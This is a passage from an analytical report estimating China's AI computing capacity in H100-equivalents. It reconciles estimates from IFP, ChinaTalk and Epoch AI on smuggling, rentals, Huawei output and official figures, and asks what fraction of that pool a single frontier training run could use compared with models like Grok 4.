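But IFP may not have reached its total that way, because it has published a much lower estimate of Huawei's output. The Hudson Institute quotes IFP as expecting Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. At 2.5 H100e each, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. If IFP kept that range in its October report, at least about 390,000 H100e of this row's increase must come from somewhere else. IFP might have expected more licensed H200s to arrive than actually arrived, or started from a larger stock.

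Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute for the end of 2025 is already about 210,000 H100e above ChinaTalk's. Getting from Epoch AI's median to IFP's figure would take another 350,000 H100e in 2026. That is less than Epoch AI's numbers imply for 2025, and less than the 480,000 to 620,000 H100e implied by the $11 billion of trade that Nanos and colleagues found for 2026. IFP's smuggling estimate looks cautious against that evidence.

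The estimates of rented compute are nearly identical, which is odd because they are a year apart. Emberson found that the world's stock of AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, ChinaTalk's 1.0 million would have grown to 3.4 million by the end of 2026. Either Chinese companies' rentals grew far more slowly than the world's stock or, more likely, IFP thinks these companies rented much less in 2025 than ChinaTalk estimates.

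The unit probably explains little of the gap between the two totals. Both are in H100-equivalents, and IFP's number would be higher only if it had used total processing power instead of 8-bit speed to convert chips. If it did, and B300s made up half of its smuggled and rented compute, that would account for about 300,000 H100e.

If IFP's figures for Chinese chips resemble Epoch AI's, the difference in dates explains about 1.5 million of the 1.8 million gap, and different evidence on smuggling explains most of the rest. With IFP's lower estimate for Huawei, the difference in dates explains closer to half of the gap.

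The headline of 정's article puts China's dependence on Nvidia at 46%, a figure from the IFP report. This is the sum of the rented and smuggled shares, so it leaves out the Nvidia chips that China bought legally. Foreign chips of all kinds make up 68% of ChinaTalk's total, and IFP expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of China's compute in 2027.

ServerNews also reports that IFP puts the US advantage in AI training compute at roughly 16-fold. This can't be a ratio of total compute, because 16 times 4.6 million H100e is 74 million, more than the world would have at the end of 2026 if its stock grew 3.3-fold from 20 million.

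### Working back from demand

Nick Corvino based ChinaTalk's second estimate on the work that Chinese AI systems do, whereas Aqib Zakaria counted the chips. They compared their totals only after finishing them, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

Corvino first estimates how much compute China needs to run its models. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance, recommendation systems and other services would need 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Because demand falls at night and services need spare capacity for busy periods, he assumes that installed inference chips are in use 55% of the time, which raises the requirement to 431,000 H100e.

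For training, he starts from DeepSeek's V3, which the company said took 2.788 million H800-hours. He adds 50% because he suspects Chinese laboratories of understating their compute. He then estimates the yearly needs of five large laboratories, ten medium-sized ones and five state or military-linked organisations, plus image models, video models and driving simulations. These total 298 million H100e-hours. If training clusters work for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training.

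The last step allows for chips that are in transit, newly installed, held in reserve or waiting for the next training run. Corvino assumes that 20% of the whole fleet is operating at any moment:

(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 298,000,000 ÷ 2,336) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

That step multiplies everything before it by five. Using 30% instead of 20% gives 1.9 million, and 10% gives 5.6 million.

It also seems to count idle time twice. The first part of the formula already includes inference chips that sit idle 45% of the time and training chips that sit idle for eight months a year. If 20% is the share of all chips operating at a given moment, as Corvino defines it, he should divide only the compute actually in operation by it. That is 237,000 H100e for inference and an average of 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year):

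(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million H100e

On this reading, his range of 10% to 30% gives 0.9 to 2.7 million, and even the top of that range is below his published central estimate. The corrected figure is also below the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China, so subtracting one from the other no longer gives an estimate of rented compute.

Corvino may have meant that 20% of the chips are in regular service, in which case it is right to divide the larger number by 20%. But four fifths of China's chips would then be idle, which is hard to believe when the price of an H200 server there has tripled in a year. Delivery and installation times can't explain that many idle chips. If purchases grew 2.5-fold a year, like world sales, and every chip took six months to enter service, only 37% of the stock would be waiting, and the total would be about 890,000 H100e.

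Some of the workload figures are also weakly supported. The largest inference category is business use, at 50,000 H100e. Corvino starts from OpenAI's statement that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, those minimums require 41,000 H100e. He raises this to about 125,000 for the whole United States, largely by judging how successful OpenAI's competitors are, and assumes that China needs 40% as much.

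Corvino's estimate converts tokens to chips at different rates for different users. He assigns about 1,000 H100e to 300 million casual users who each use roughly 1,000 tokens a day. That is 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour, nearly sixteen times the rate he uses for businesses. Casual users may well get smaller models that need less compute, but at the business rate they would need almost 16,000 H100e. Recommendation systems, surveillance, military uses and anything he missed make up another 32% of inference, and he says he is least confident in the part that includes surveillance and the military.

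The training estimate may be too low because V3 is an old benchmark. Cunningham's estimate of 1.7 million chip-days for Meituan's LongCat 2.0 converts to about 14 million H100e-hours, more than three times what Corvino assumes for V3. Fewer than two dozen runs of that size would use up Corvino's national training budget.

All this makes the agreement between the two ChinaTalk estimates less impressive than it looks. Even if both were unbiased and their published ranges were right, they would fall within 5% of each other only about one time in eleven. Corvino acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The demand estimate still shows that China could run the services he lists, and train the models, with well under a million H100e. If China has 2.8 million, either its companies are doing much more with AI than he found or they are using their chips badly.

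The two totals use slightly different units. The supply count rates chips by peak arithmetic speed, while the demand estimate uses the number of tokens an H100 would produce. China's 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100e by peak speed, but they produce far more tokens than that many H100s would. Its Ascends probably produce fewer tokens than their H100e rating implies.

Moonshot AI's plans provide a narrower check on rented compute. 정 reports that the company expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad. If compute alone set the pace, Moonshot would be getting at least half of its training compute from foreign data centres. IFP puts the national share at 24% and ChinaTalk puts it at 36%, but Moonshot may not be typical, and both figures include chips that run models as well as chips that train them.

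### China's official figure

A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article points to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration. According to the comment, the speech put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. That is 1,590 exaflops, or 1.59 × 10²¹ operations a second. Without a stated precision, it could mean two quite different numbers of H100s:

at 8 bits: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 0.8 million H100e

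at 16 bits: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 0.989 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The 16-bit reading seems more likely. A national total needs a format that most of the country's chips can use, and Huawei's 910C does not support the 8-bit format that Epoch AI uses to rate the H100. The 8-bit reading is also hard to reconcile with the sales data. ChinaTalk counts 1.4 million H100e of lawfully bought and Chinese-made chips, and under the 8-bit reading the official total would omit two fifths of that compute.

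At 16-bit precision, the figure falls between ChinaTalk's counts with smuggled chips (1.8 million) and without them (1.4 million). It therefore supports the rough size of the possession count but provides almost no evidence about smuggling. The officials may have included smuggled chips, since owning one is not an offence in China, or the owners may have chosen not to report them.

Which machines are counted could also change the total. A census of working data centres would miss chips that have not been installed, and a survey of planned capacity could include data centres that have not yet received their chips. The official total would be higher if it included older or smaller processors that ChinaTalk leaves out, or if it used advertised speeds for Nvidia chips, which can be double the dense speeds used to calculate the H100e. A total in exaflops can be compared with the others only if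 its publisher states the number format, the types of chip and whether the machines were running.

If the official figure describes computing power located in China, it should not include capacity that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Japan. Comparing it with ChinaTalk's 2.8 million would then make it look much too low, even though the two may hardly disagree.

### Looking for the data centres

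Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, so analysts can also look for the buildings needed to house the chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimate that the campus has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI servers, and describe it as one of the largest data centres in China by computing capacity. It has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

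A national survey of this kind would have to find roughly 1.3 gigawatts of AI capacity, four or five times Horinger's. That is the power the 1.8 million H100e inside China would draw at 0.7 kilowatts each, and the Supermicro servers discussed earlier needed at least that much. The real figure is probably higher because Huawei's chips do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's.

That much capacity is not implausible for a country of China's size, and it could be spread over dozens of smaller sites. But a building's power supply shows only how many chips it could hold. Cottier and Bye use Huawei's documentation to infer that much of Horinger is for AI, and similar documentation is unlikely to exist for a building full of smuggled servers. Satellite surveys are therefore better for checking claims about large clusters than the national total.

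### Who makes the estimates

Most of the estimators have a stake in the policies their estimates inform. IFP wants the US government to tighten access to foreign data centres, make smuggling harder and restrict legal sales further. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which draws on a report by IFP authors, lists "extending the US AI lead over China" among its aims. An institute with that aim might be tempted to give high estimates for smuggling and rentals because it wants those channels closed.

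The published shares don't show an obvious bias of that kind. IFP attributes 46% of China's compute to the two channels, compared with 52% in ChinaTalk's figures. IFP's range for Huawei deserves more suspicion, because it is far below Epoch AI's and export controls look more effective if China can't replace the chips it loses. But an unbiased forecast could also have missed Huawei's switch to cheaper memory, as Patel and colleagues did in 2025.

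ChinaTalk wants cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report Chinese customers to the government. Its argument depends more on the total being uncertain than on the total being high, so ChinaTalk has little reason to exaggerate the central estimate.

Epoch AI's stake is less obvious, but it shares models and data with Grunewald and Fist and with ChinaTalk, and it thanks Grunewald for comments on its ownership data. When these estimates agree, they often rest on the same evidence.

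SemiAnalysis, which published the 1.5-gigawatt figure from Nanos and colleagues, sells data on the chip industry. Striking numbers attract customers, but errors hurt the firm's business because its clients use its figures to make investments.

Nvidia has an interest in playing down smuggling, since evidence of it invites tighter controls on the company's sales. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026) reports that about 22% of Nvidia's revenue is billed to Singapore, but more than 99% of the equipment goes elsewhere. Nvidia has said that a billing address is not a delivery address and has denied that the chips were being diverted to China.

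Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that the company had broken no trade laws. That could be true even if its customers smuggled many chips. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese possession at $10 billion. At the prices used earlier for smuggled servers, that would buy 440,000 to 565,000 H100e, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure and below Epoch AI's median.

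Stricter enforcement will make future estimates harder to compare with these. 정 reports that the US government had eight export control officers abroad in 2025 and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026, and 65 a year later if Congress funds them. More officers should find a larger share of the smuggling. An estimator who still assumes that investigators find a quarter of it would then report a growing trade even if smugglers were moving fewer chips.

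## How much of the pool one training run could use

China could use about 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, but no developer could have trained one model on all of it. A training run needs chips that one organisation controls for months and that can exchange results quickly. The usable fraction is the share of the pool that someone could gather for a single run. It is the last term in the formula that converts chips into training compute:

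training FLOP = H100e × peak speed × utilisation × seconds × usable fraction

Take the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, a utilisation of 35% and a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If every chip were usable, one million H100e would perform:

1,000,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Each H100e therefore contributes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Every comparison has to use the same run length, because a developer with fewer chips can train for longer. Cunningham calculates that a run the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take 90 days on 27,000 Ascend 950DTs or 30 days on 81,000. A hundred days is already a long time to give to one model. Cunningham thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of a development programme's compute, with the rest going to experiments and post-training, and a fifth of a year is 73 days.

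The 35% figure suits Nvidia's chips better than Huawei's. Cunningham's base case implies about 21% for Ascends once failures and restarts are included, so a cluster of Ascends would deliver about 60% of what the formula gives. Nvidia chips that train at 8 bits could deliver more than the formula gives, because that format doubles their peak speed.

### Who controls the chips

By mid-2024 China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres, according to Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025). If those sites held all 1.8 million H100e inside China, they would average about 7,200 each, enough for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

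Some plans are more concentrated than that average. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes projects mostly in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. In those plans, 80,500 of the chips provide 70% of the capacity. But even if all 80,500 went to one building, they would make up less than 3% of the national pool.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute when China had about 15%. That is around 7% of the national total. By the same estimates, the United States had 75% of the world's compute and Google had about 15%. Google, the American company with the most compute, therefore had a fifth of its country's total, and it did not use all of that for AI. Giving a single Chinese training run more than a fifth of the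 pool assumes more concentration than any American company has reached.

### Horinger and the other large sites

Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus has up to 286 megawatts of capacity for AI. The estimate covers four buildings with dense cooling equipment, whose capacity they judged from the type, size and number of cooling units. They excluded the campus's north zone, where nearly identical buildings have far fewer cooling towers. Three of the four buildings show signs of operation, such as fans that were moving when the satellite passed over.

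Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye infer them from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips enter use four months after they are sold. They estimate about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger* (2026), projects that the fourth building will raise the total to 104,000 H100e in late December. The servers would then have 216 megawatts rather than 286, because the estimate assumes that only about 76% of the racks are occupied, the rate reported for the district.

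In 100 days, 81,000 H100e would perform 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the formula, or about 1.5 × 10²⁶ at Cunningham's utilisation rate for Ascends. Horinger has about a ninth of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026, but less than 2% of the 4.6 million H100e that IFP estimates for China at the end of 2026. Colossus 2, a single American site, has roughly 1.1 million H100e, which is about fourteen times as much compute as Horinger and a quarter of IFP's total for China.

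At least one Chinese site is probably larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a campus run by VNET has had 123,000 H100e since December 2025, which was 4% of the whole pool at the time and 7% of the compute inside China. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 388,000 H100e in late 2027. VNET has said that the campus handles training requests, and Epoch AI speculates that ByteDance uses it.

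DeepSeek plans a similar concentration of chips. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Each chip equals 0.55 H100e at the 16-bit speed Lockwood lists for the fastest version, so 160,000 would equal about 88,000 H100e. With slower versions, the total would be closer to 80,000 H100e, about what Horinger has now.

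Those chips will not be available soon. 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) reports that shortages of advanced memory limit 950DT production to hundreds of thousands of chips this year, and that Huawei may need more than a year to fill the order. The site could start partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

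DeepSeek also wants the chips for running its models and has no current plans to train on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT with training in mind. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years because the software for Chinese chips is weaker. A large cluster of Ascends therefore adds less to the usable fraction than its size suggests, though DeepSeek could decide to train on them if it lost access to Nvidia chips.

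### Chips that are busy serving users

In Corvino's demand estimate for ChinaTalk, training uses 23% of the compute in service, or 128,000 H100e, and running models uses the rest. Twenty developers and state organisations share most of the training compute.

Training's share could fall quickly. Corvino considers a year in which demand for running models grows fivefold while training stays flat, which would cut training's share to 6%. He held training flat because he did not know whether it would rise or fall, so the figure illustrates what growth in use could do and is not a forecast.

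A government or large company could, however, serve its users with H20s and keep faster chips for training. China has 1.5 million H20s, which ChinaTalk rates highly for running models. Even if each did only a third as much of that work as an H100, together they could replace 498,000 H100s, more than the 431,000 that Corvino thinks China needs for it.

The H20s may belong to companies with no spare capacity, and Corvino's estimate of demand may be too low. But it would be too pessimistic to subtract all the chips needed to serve users from the training pool, one for one in H100e.

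### Training on a mixture of chips

A developer that can't get enough chips of one type might combine several types. Cunningham doubts that this works well at scale, because each manufacturer has its own software, communication system and number formats. Developers more often give each type of chip a separate job.

The most informative test so far comes from Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*. They trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 1,024 chips, 256 from each of four types. They had first trained the same model on each type alone, and they compared the mixed cluster's speed with the sum of the four separate speeds. The result depended on the batch, the amount of text that the model processes between updates:

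| Cluster | Batch kept at 2 million tokens | Larger batch |
|---|---|---|
| 768 chips of three types | 90% | 109% (6 million tokens) |
| 1,024 chips of four types | 77% | 104% (8 million tokens) |

The mixed cluster could exceed 100% because different parts of the model need different amounts of memory. Chips with plenty of memory handled the early layers, which need the most. Faster chips with less memory handled the later layers, so they could skip some of the extra calculation they would otherwise have needed to save memory.

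The separate tests also show why peak speed is a poor guide to training performance. One chip type had a peak speed at least 1.5 times that of Nvidia's A100 but only 32 gigabytes of memory. It processed 99.5 tokens a second per chip, while two types with lower peak speeds than the A100 processed 137 and 144.

Other experiments are much smaller. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026), a mixture of the two makes reached 98% of the speed of Nvidia chips alone on a model with about 8 billion parameters, and 94% on one with about 7 billion. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *HetCCL*, tested communication software for chips from four manufacturers and sped up training by up to 17%. They say such work is useful because cloud customers often cannot get many identical servers at once.

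Mixing chips thus seems to reduce their speed by between zero and a quarter, at least in clusters of about a thousand. The largest cluster in Tang and colleagues' experiments had 2,432 chips, about a twentieth as many as Meituan used for LongCat 2.0, and the losses at LongCat's scale are unknown. Mixing chips also takes skilled people away from improving models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* counts the engineering time that Chinese laboratories spend adapting their models to domestic chips as part of the burden of scarcity.

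A developer that avoided mixing chip types could use only one type. The most numerous in ChinaTalk's count inside China is the Ascend 910C, with 650,000 chips. These make up 18% of the 2.8 million H100e and belong to many different owners.

### Training across several sites

Developers can also link data centres. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 at more than one site, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), though neither company has disclosed how far apart the sites were. In the usual method, called data parallelism, each site trains its own copy of the model on different text, and the sites regularly combine what the copies have learned.

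Published experiments on Chinese hardware are tiny by comparison. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a test with 64 Ascend chips in three data centres, linked at 3.2 terabits per second over 120 kilometres. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) simulates up to 8,192 chips at two sites up to 1,000 kilometres apart, and notes that nobody had systematically studied how fibre delay affects training efficiency.

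The link's capacity is likely to matter more than its delay. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back. But a full set of updates for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, is 3.2 terabytes, which would take about 8 seconds to cross a link as fast as GeoPipe's.

Suppose two sites the size of Horinger trained such a model together, with 48 billion active parameters and a batch of 60 million tokens. At 35% utilisation, they would finish the calculations for each batch in about a third of a second:

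6 × 48 billion × 60 million ÷ (162,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35) ≈ 0.3 seconds

The chips would then spend about 25 times as long waiting as calculating. The developer could install a link that is 25 times faster or combine the copies less often, but copies that train separately for longer drift apart and may learn less well. It could also place different layers of the model at different sites, and the sites would then exchange intermediate results instead of updates. A denser model would ease the problem because it needs more calculation for each byte of updates.

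Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post by a data-centre contractor, relays a much larger claim, that a Chinese network linking 40 cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. We can't tell whether that applies to a large training run without knowing which model ran on how many chips. The experience of OpenAI and Google is better evidence that linking sites is feasible for a company that can pay for enough fibre.

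### Smuggled machines

Smuggled chips are among the best China has for training, and Corvino expects developers to reserve smuggled Blackwells for it, but gathering enough of them is difficult. At the middle of Epoch AI's range, a vendor handles about 1,565 chips a year. If they were all H100s, they could perform 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, about half of what Meituan needed. A developer that wanted 100,000 chips would have to buy a year's stock from 64 vendors, out of perhaps 75 in the market.

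If all the servers in the Supermicro diversion case reached one owner in China, their 141,000 H100e would make a bigger cluster than VNET's. There is no public evidence that any buyer assembled such a cluster. The owner would also have to keep the cluster running without Nvidia's help, and in a synchronised training run one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others.

### The argument that only concentration matters

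In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas argues that China needs only enough concentrated compute for one laboratory to match the best American ones, so national totals are the wrong comparison. Similarly, a country can deter a nuclear attack with fewer warheads than its rival. Before the end of 2025, he judged that China could already build a cluster of 100,000 chips, as large as the leading American clusters at the time, and could possibly keep pace as those grew to 300,000 or 500,000. He expected the Chinese government to centralise chips for this purpose.

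In the formula, doubling the usable fraction has the same effect as doubling the pool, and a government can probably raise the fraction faster than it can double chip production.

Counting chips instead of compute makes the task look easier than it is. *China's AI computing power breaks new ground at WAIC* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes the Sugon 8000 as the country's first fully domestic cluster of 100,000 cards. If each card were as fast as Huawei's 910B, the cluster would provide 34,000 H100e of compute, less than half as much as Horinger.

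Frontier clusters have also grown. To match the 1.1 million H100e at Colossus 2, China would have to concentrate a quarter of all the compute that IFP estimates it will have access to at the end of 2026. The Chinese government cannot requisition rented chips in Malaysia or Japan, and without rented capacity the share rises to about a third. The share would be higher still if most of the chips were Ascends.

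In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, China starts centralising its compute in 2026 and soon has two thirds of it in one national project. That project would have 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American company. Even near-total concentration would leave China slightly behind. Harithas concedes that a patchwork of chips will stop being enough once a frontier run needs millions of them, which he expects by 2030.

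### What requisition would cost, and who would notice

Chinese officials are already overseeing the allocation of the remaining high-end chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tom's Hardware. The same report says that state-funded data centres are not allowed to use foreign chips. That rule would hinder a national project that needed Nvidia hardware, unless the government made an exception.

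A gentler approach would be to free a large site for training by moving its other work to smaller ones. The latest Five-Year Plan calls for further work on a national network that pools compute and sends jobs to wherever there is room, as Kendra Schaefer explains in DigiChina's *Forum*. Such a network could redirect users' requests in this way, though it does not turn distant data centres into one training cluster.

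Requisitioning enough chips to match Colossus 2 would be far more disruptive. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e and cost about $79,000 per H100e to build and equip. At those rates, 1.1 million H100e of Ascends would draw about 2.3 gigawatts, eight times the capacity of Horinger's four AI buildings, and would have cost nearly $90 billion to build and equip. Most of the companies that gave up their chips would have to stop developing their own models during the run, and probably cut services too.

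Moving the chips to one place would add months. Horinger's first AI building took 20 months from the start of land clearing to operation, and Epoch AI allows three months to fit out a finished building with servers. A chip that spent three months in transit and installation would be idle for almost as long as the 100-day run. Using the chips where they are would avoid this delay but require fast links between sites.

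These two approaches also differ in how visible they are. A new site large enough for a million H100e would show up in satellite images long before any training began there. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one method of verifying future AI agreements because they do not depend on what companies choose to publish. Harithas suggests that China could hide a cluster at an aluminium smelter or near a hydroelectric dam, where heavy power use is normal, and that Americans might not discover a breakthrough until one or two years later. The electricity use might go unnoticed, but the servers would still need cooling equipment, which Cottier and Bye used to identify the AI buildings at Horinger.

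Requisitioning chips in place would be much harder to see from above, because the same buildings would keep drawing power and giving off heat. The signs would be commercial, as services became slower or more expensive and laboratories delayed their models. A few companies could hide this for a while, but a third of the country's compute could hardly be requisitioned without many people knowing, even if outsiders did not learn what the chips were doing.

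### Three usable fractions

The table applies fractions of 5%, 10% and 30% to ChinaTalk's totals for the end of 2025.

| Usable fraction | H100e, whole pool | FLOP in 100 days | H100e, chips inside China only | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 142,000 | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 91,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 10% | 285,000 | 8.5 × 10²⁶ | 182,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 30% | 854,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 546,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

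A single run would use 5% of the pool if one company devoted a site slightly larger than VNET's to it, using one type of chip, while everyone else carried on as before. This estimate is the best supported of the three, though it is well above anything a Chinese developer has disclosed. Meituan's 50,000 chips, if they were 910Bs, amounted to about 17,000 H100e, or 0.6% of the pool.

To use 10% of the pool in one training run, a company would have to link two or three of the largest sites in China or have a very large rented cluster to itself. If 23% of the pool is for training, as in Corvino's split, and the largest developer has a third of that, that developer would control about 8% of the pool. Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Johor could exceed 10% on its own if it reaches its full planned size, but the US government may end that arrangement before then.

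To use 30% of the pool for one run, the state would have to take chips from several owners and accept the damage to their businesses. If it took chips only from inside China, it would need 47% of the compute there. It would also have to combine different chips at different sites. At the 77% efficiency that Tang and colleagues measured with an unchanged batch, the state would have to gather 39% of the pool to do the work of 30%.

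## The pool compared with today's frontier models

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a published estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and still listed it as the largest known in September 2026. By the conversion formula in the previous section, a Chinese developer could match that run in 100 days with 167,000 H100e, which is 6% of the compute China could use at the end of 2025.

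Newer models have very probably used more, but their developers don't publish the numbers. Anthropic, for example, has not disclosed the parameter count, architecture or training methods of Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, according to *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*. Epoch AI's list may also be out of date. It gives the largest AI data centre as 700,000 H100e, less than half of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gave for Colossus 2 in November. (The comparison with Horinger implied about 1.1 million for the same site.)

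### How firm the published figures are

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It based this on xAI's statements about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much the company had scaled up. It warns that xAI's statements are often vague.

The chip-hours allow a check on the FLOP figure, because together they imply a utilisation:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (246 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 57%

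This is much higher than the 35% assumed for Chinese runs. xAI may have trained at 8 bits, which would mean the chips reached only about 29% of their peak. If it trained at 16 bits with 35% utilisation, the run used closer to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The comparisons below use the higher figure of 5 × 10²⁶, which makes Grok 4 harder for China to match. Counted in chip-hours, the same run would need only about 100,000 H100e for 100 days.

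Estimates for other companies' models are weaker. When a developer gives no details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that would produce the new model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which now include nearly all leading models. These do extra computation before answering, so they score higher than their training compute would suggest.

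Estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, differ by more than a factor of four. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million as an illustrative pre-training cost, which would buy about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at $2 per GPU-hour. A footnote in the same article puts the cost slightly below Grok 4's, which would mean nearly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

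### What counts as training

Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. That changed in late 2024, when they found ways to improve reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. As a result, OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many tasks.

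Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, because the model spends much of the time generating answers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training but 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, and its appendix gives an even lower range. A run that did half of its arithmetic in reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest at 35% would take 2.25 times as long as the formula predicts.

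This may hurt China less than it seems, because a developer could generate the answers on H20s and keep its faster chips for updating the model.

When a large model generates synthetic training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. For Chinese developers, the larger model may be American. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Some of the compute behind MiniMax's models was therefore outside China's pool.

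### A rough figure for 2026

Without disclosures, the size of a 2026 frontier run has to be estimated indirectly, for example by extending the past trend. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, which would put the largest run of mid-2026 at 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Another is to start from a developer's budget. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that its fleet would roughly quadruple in 2026, which implies an average of 3.8 million over the year. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development, and in 2024 final training runs accounted for 9.6% of what it spent on that half. If both shares still hold:

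3.8 million × 0.5 × 0.096 ≈ 180,000 H100e running all year ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This figure covers all of OpenAI's final runs in 2026, so the largest run would be somewhat smaller, but training at 8 bits could nearly double the total. A working figure of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times Grok 4's training compute, seems reasonable, though the true figure could easily be two or three times higher or lower.

A run of that size would have been impossible until recently. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training if OpenAI had kept making each generation about 100 times larger. By the formula, that would have taken 334,000 H100e for 100 days. OpenAI's whole fleet was about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024.

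### The pool against a single run

The table compares four versions of China's pool with Grok 4 and the working figure for 2026. The fourth version is IFP's total for the end of 2026, minus the chips IFP thinks Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Pool | FLOP in 100 days, whole pool | FLOP at a usable fraction of 10% | Multiple of Grok 4 at 10% | Share needed for 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
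| 2.8 million H100e, end of 2025 | 8.5 × 10²⁷ | 8.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 | 24% |
| 1.8 million, end of 2025, no rentals | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 | 37% |
| 4.6 million, end of 2026 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 | 15% |
| 3.5 million, end of 2026, no rentals | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 | 19% |

Even without rented chips, China could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 with a tenth of its compute. A 2026 frontier run would be much harder because it would take about a quarter of the 2025 pool, close to the 30% that would probably require the state to take chips from several owners. The 2025 rows are the fairer comparison for models released in mid-2026, because their developers had to train them on chips installed by around the start of that year.

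The usable fraction affects these results more than the size of the pool does. Raising the national estimate from its low end (2 million H100e) to its high end (5 million) multiplies the available compute by 2.5, while raising the usable fraction from 5% to 30% multiplies it by six.

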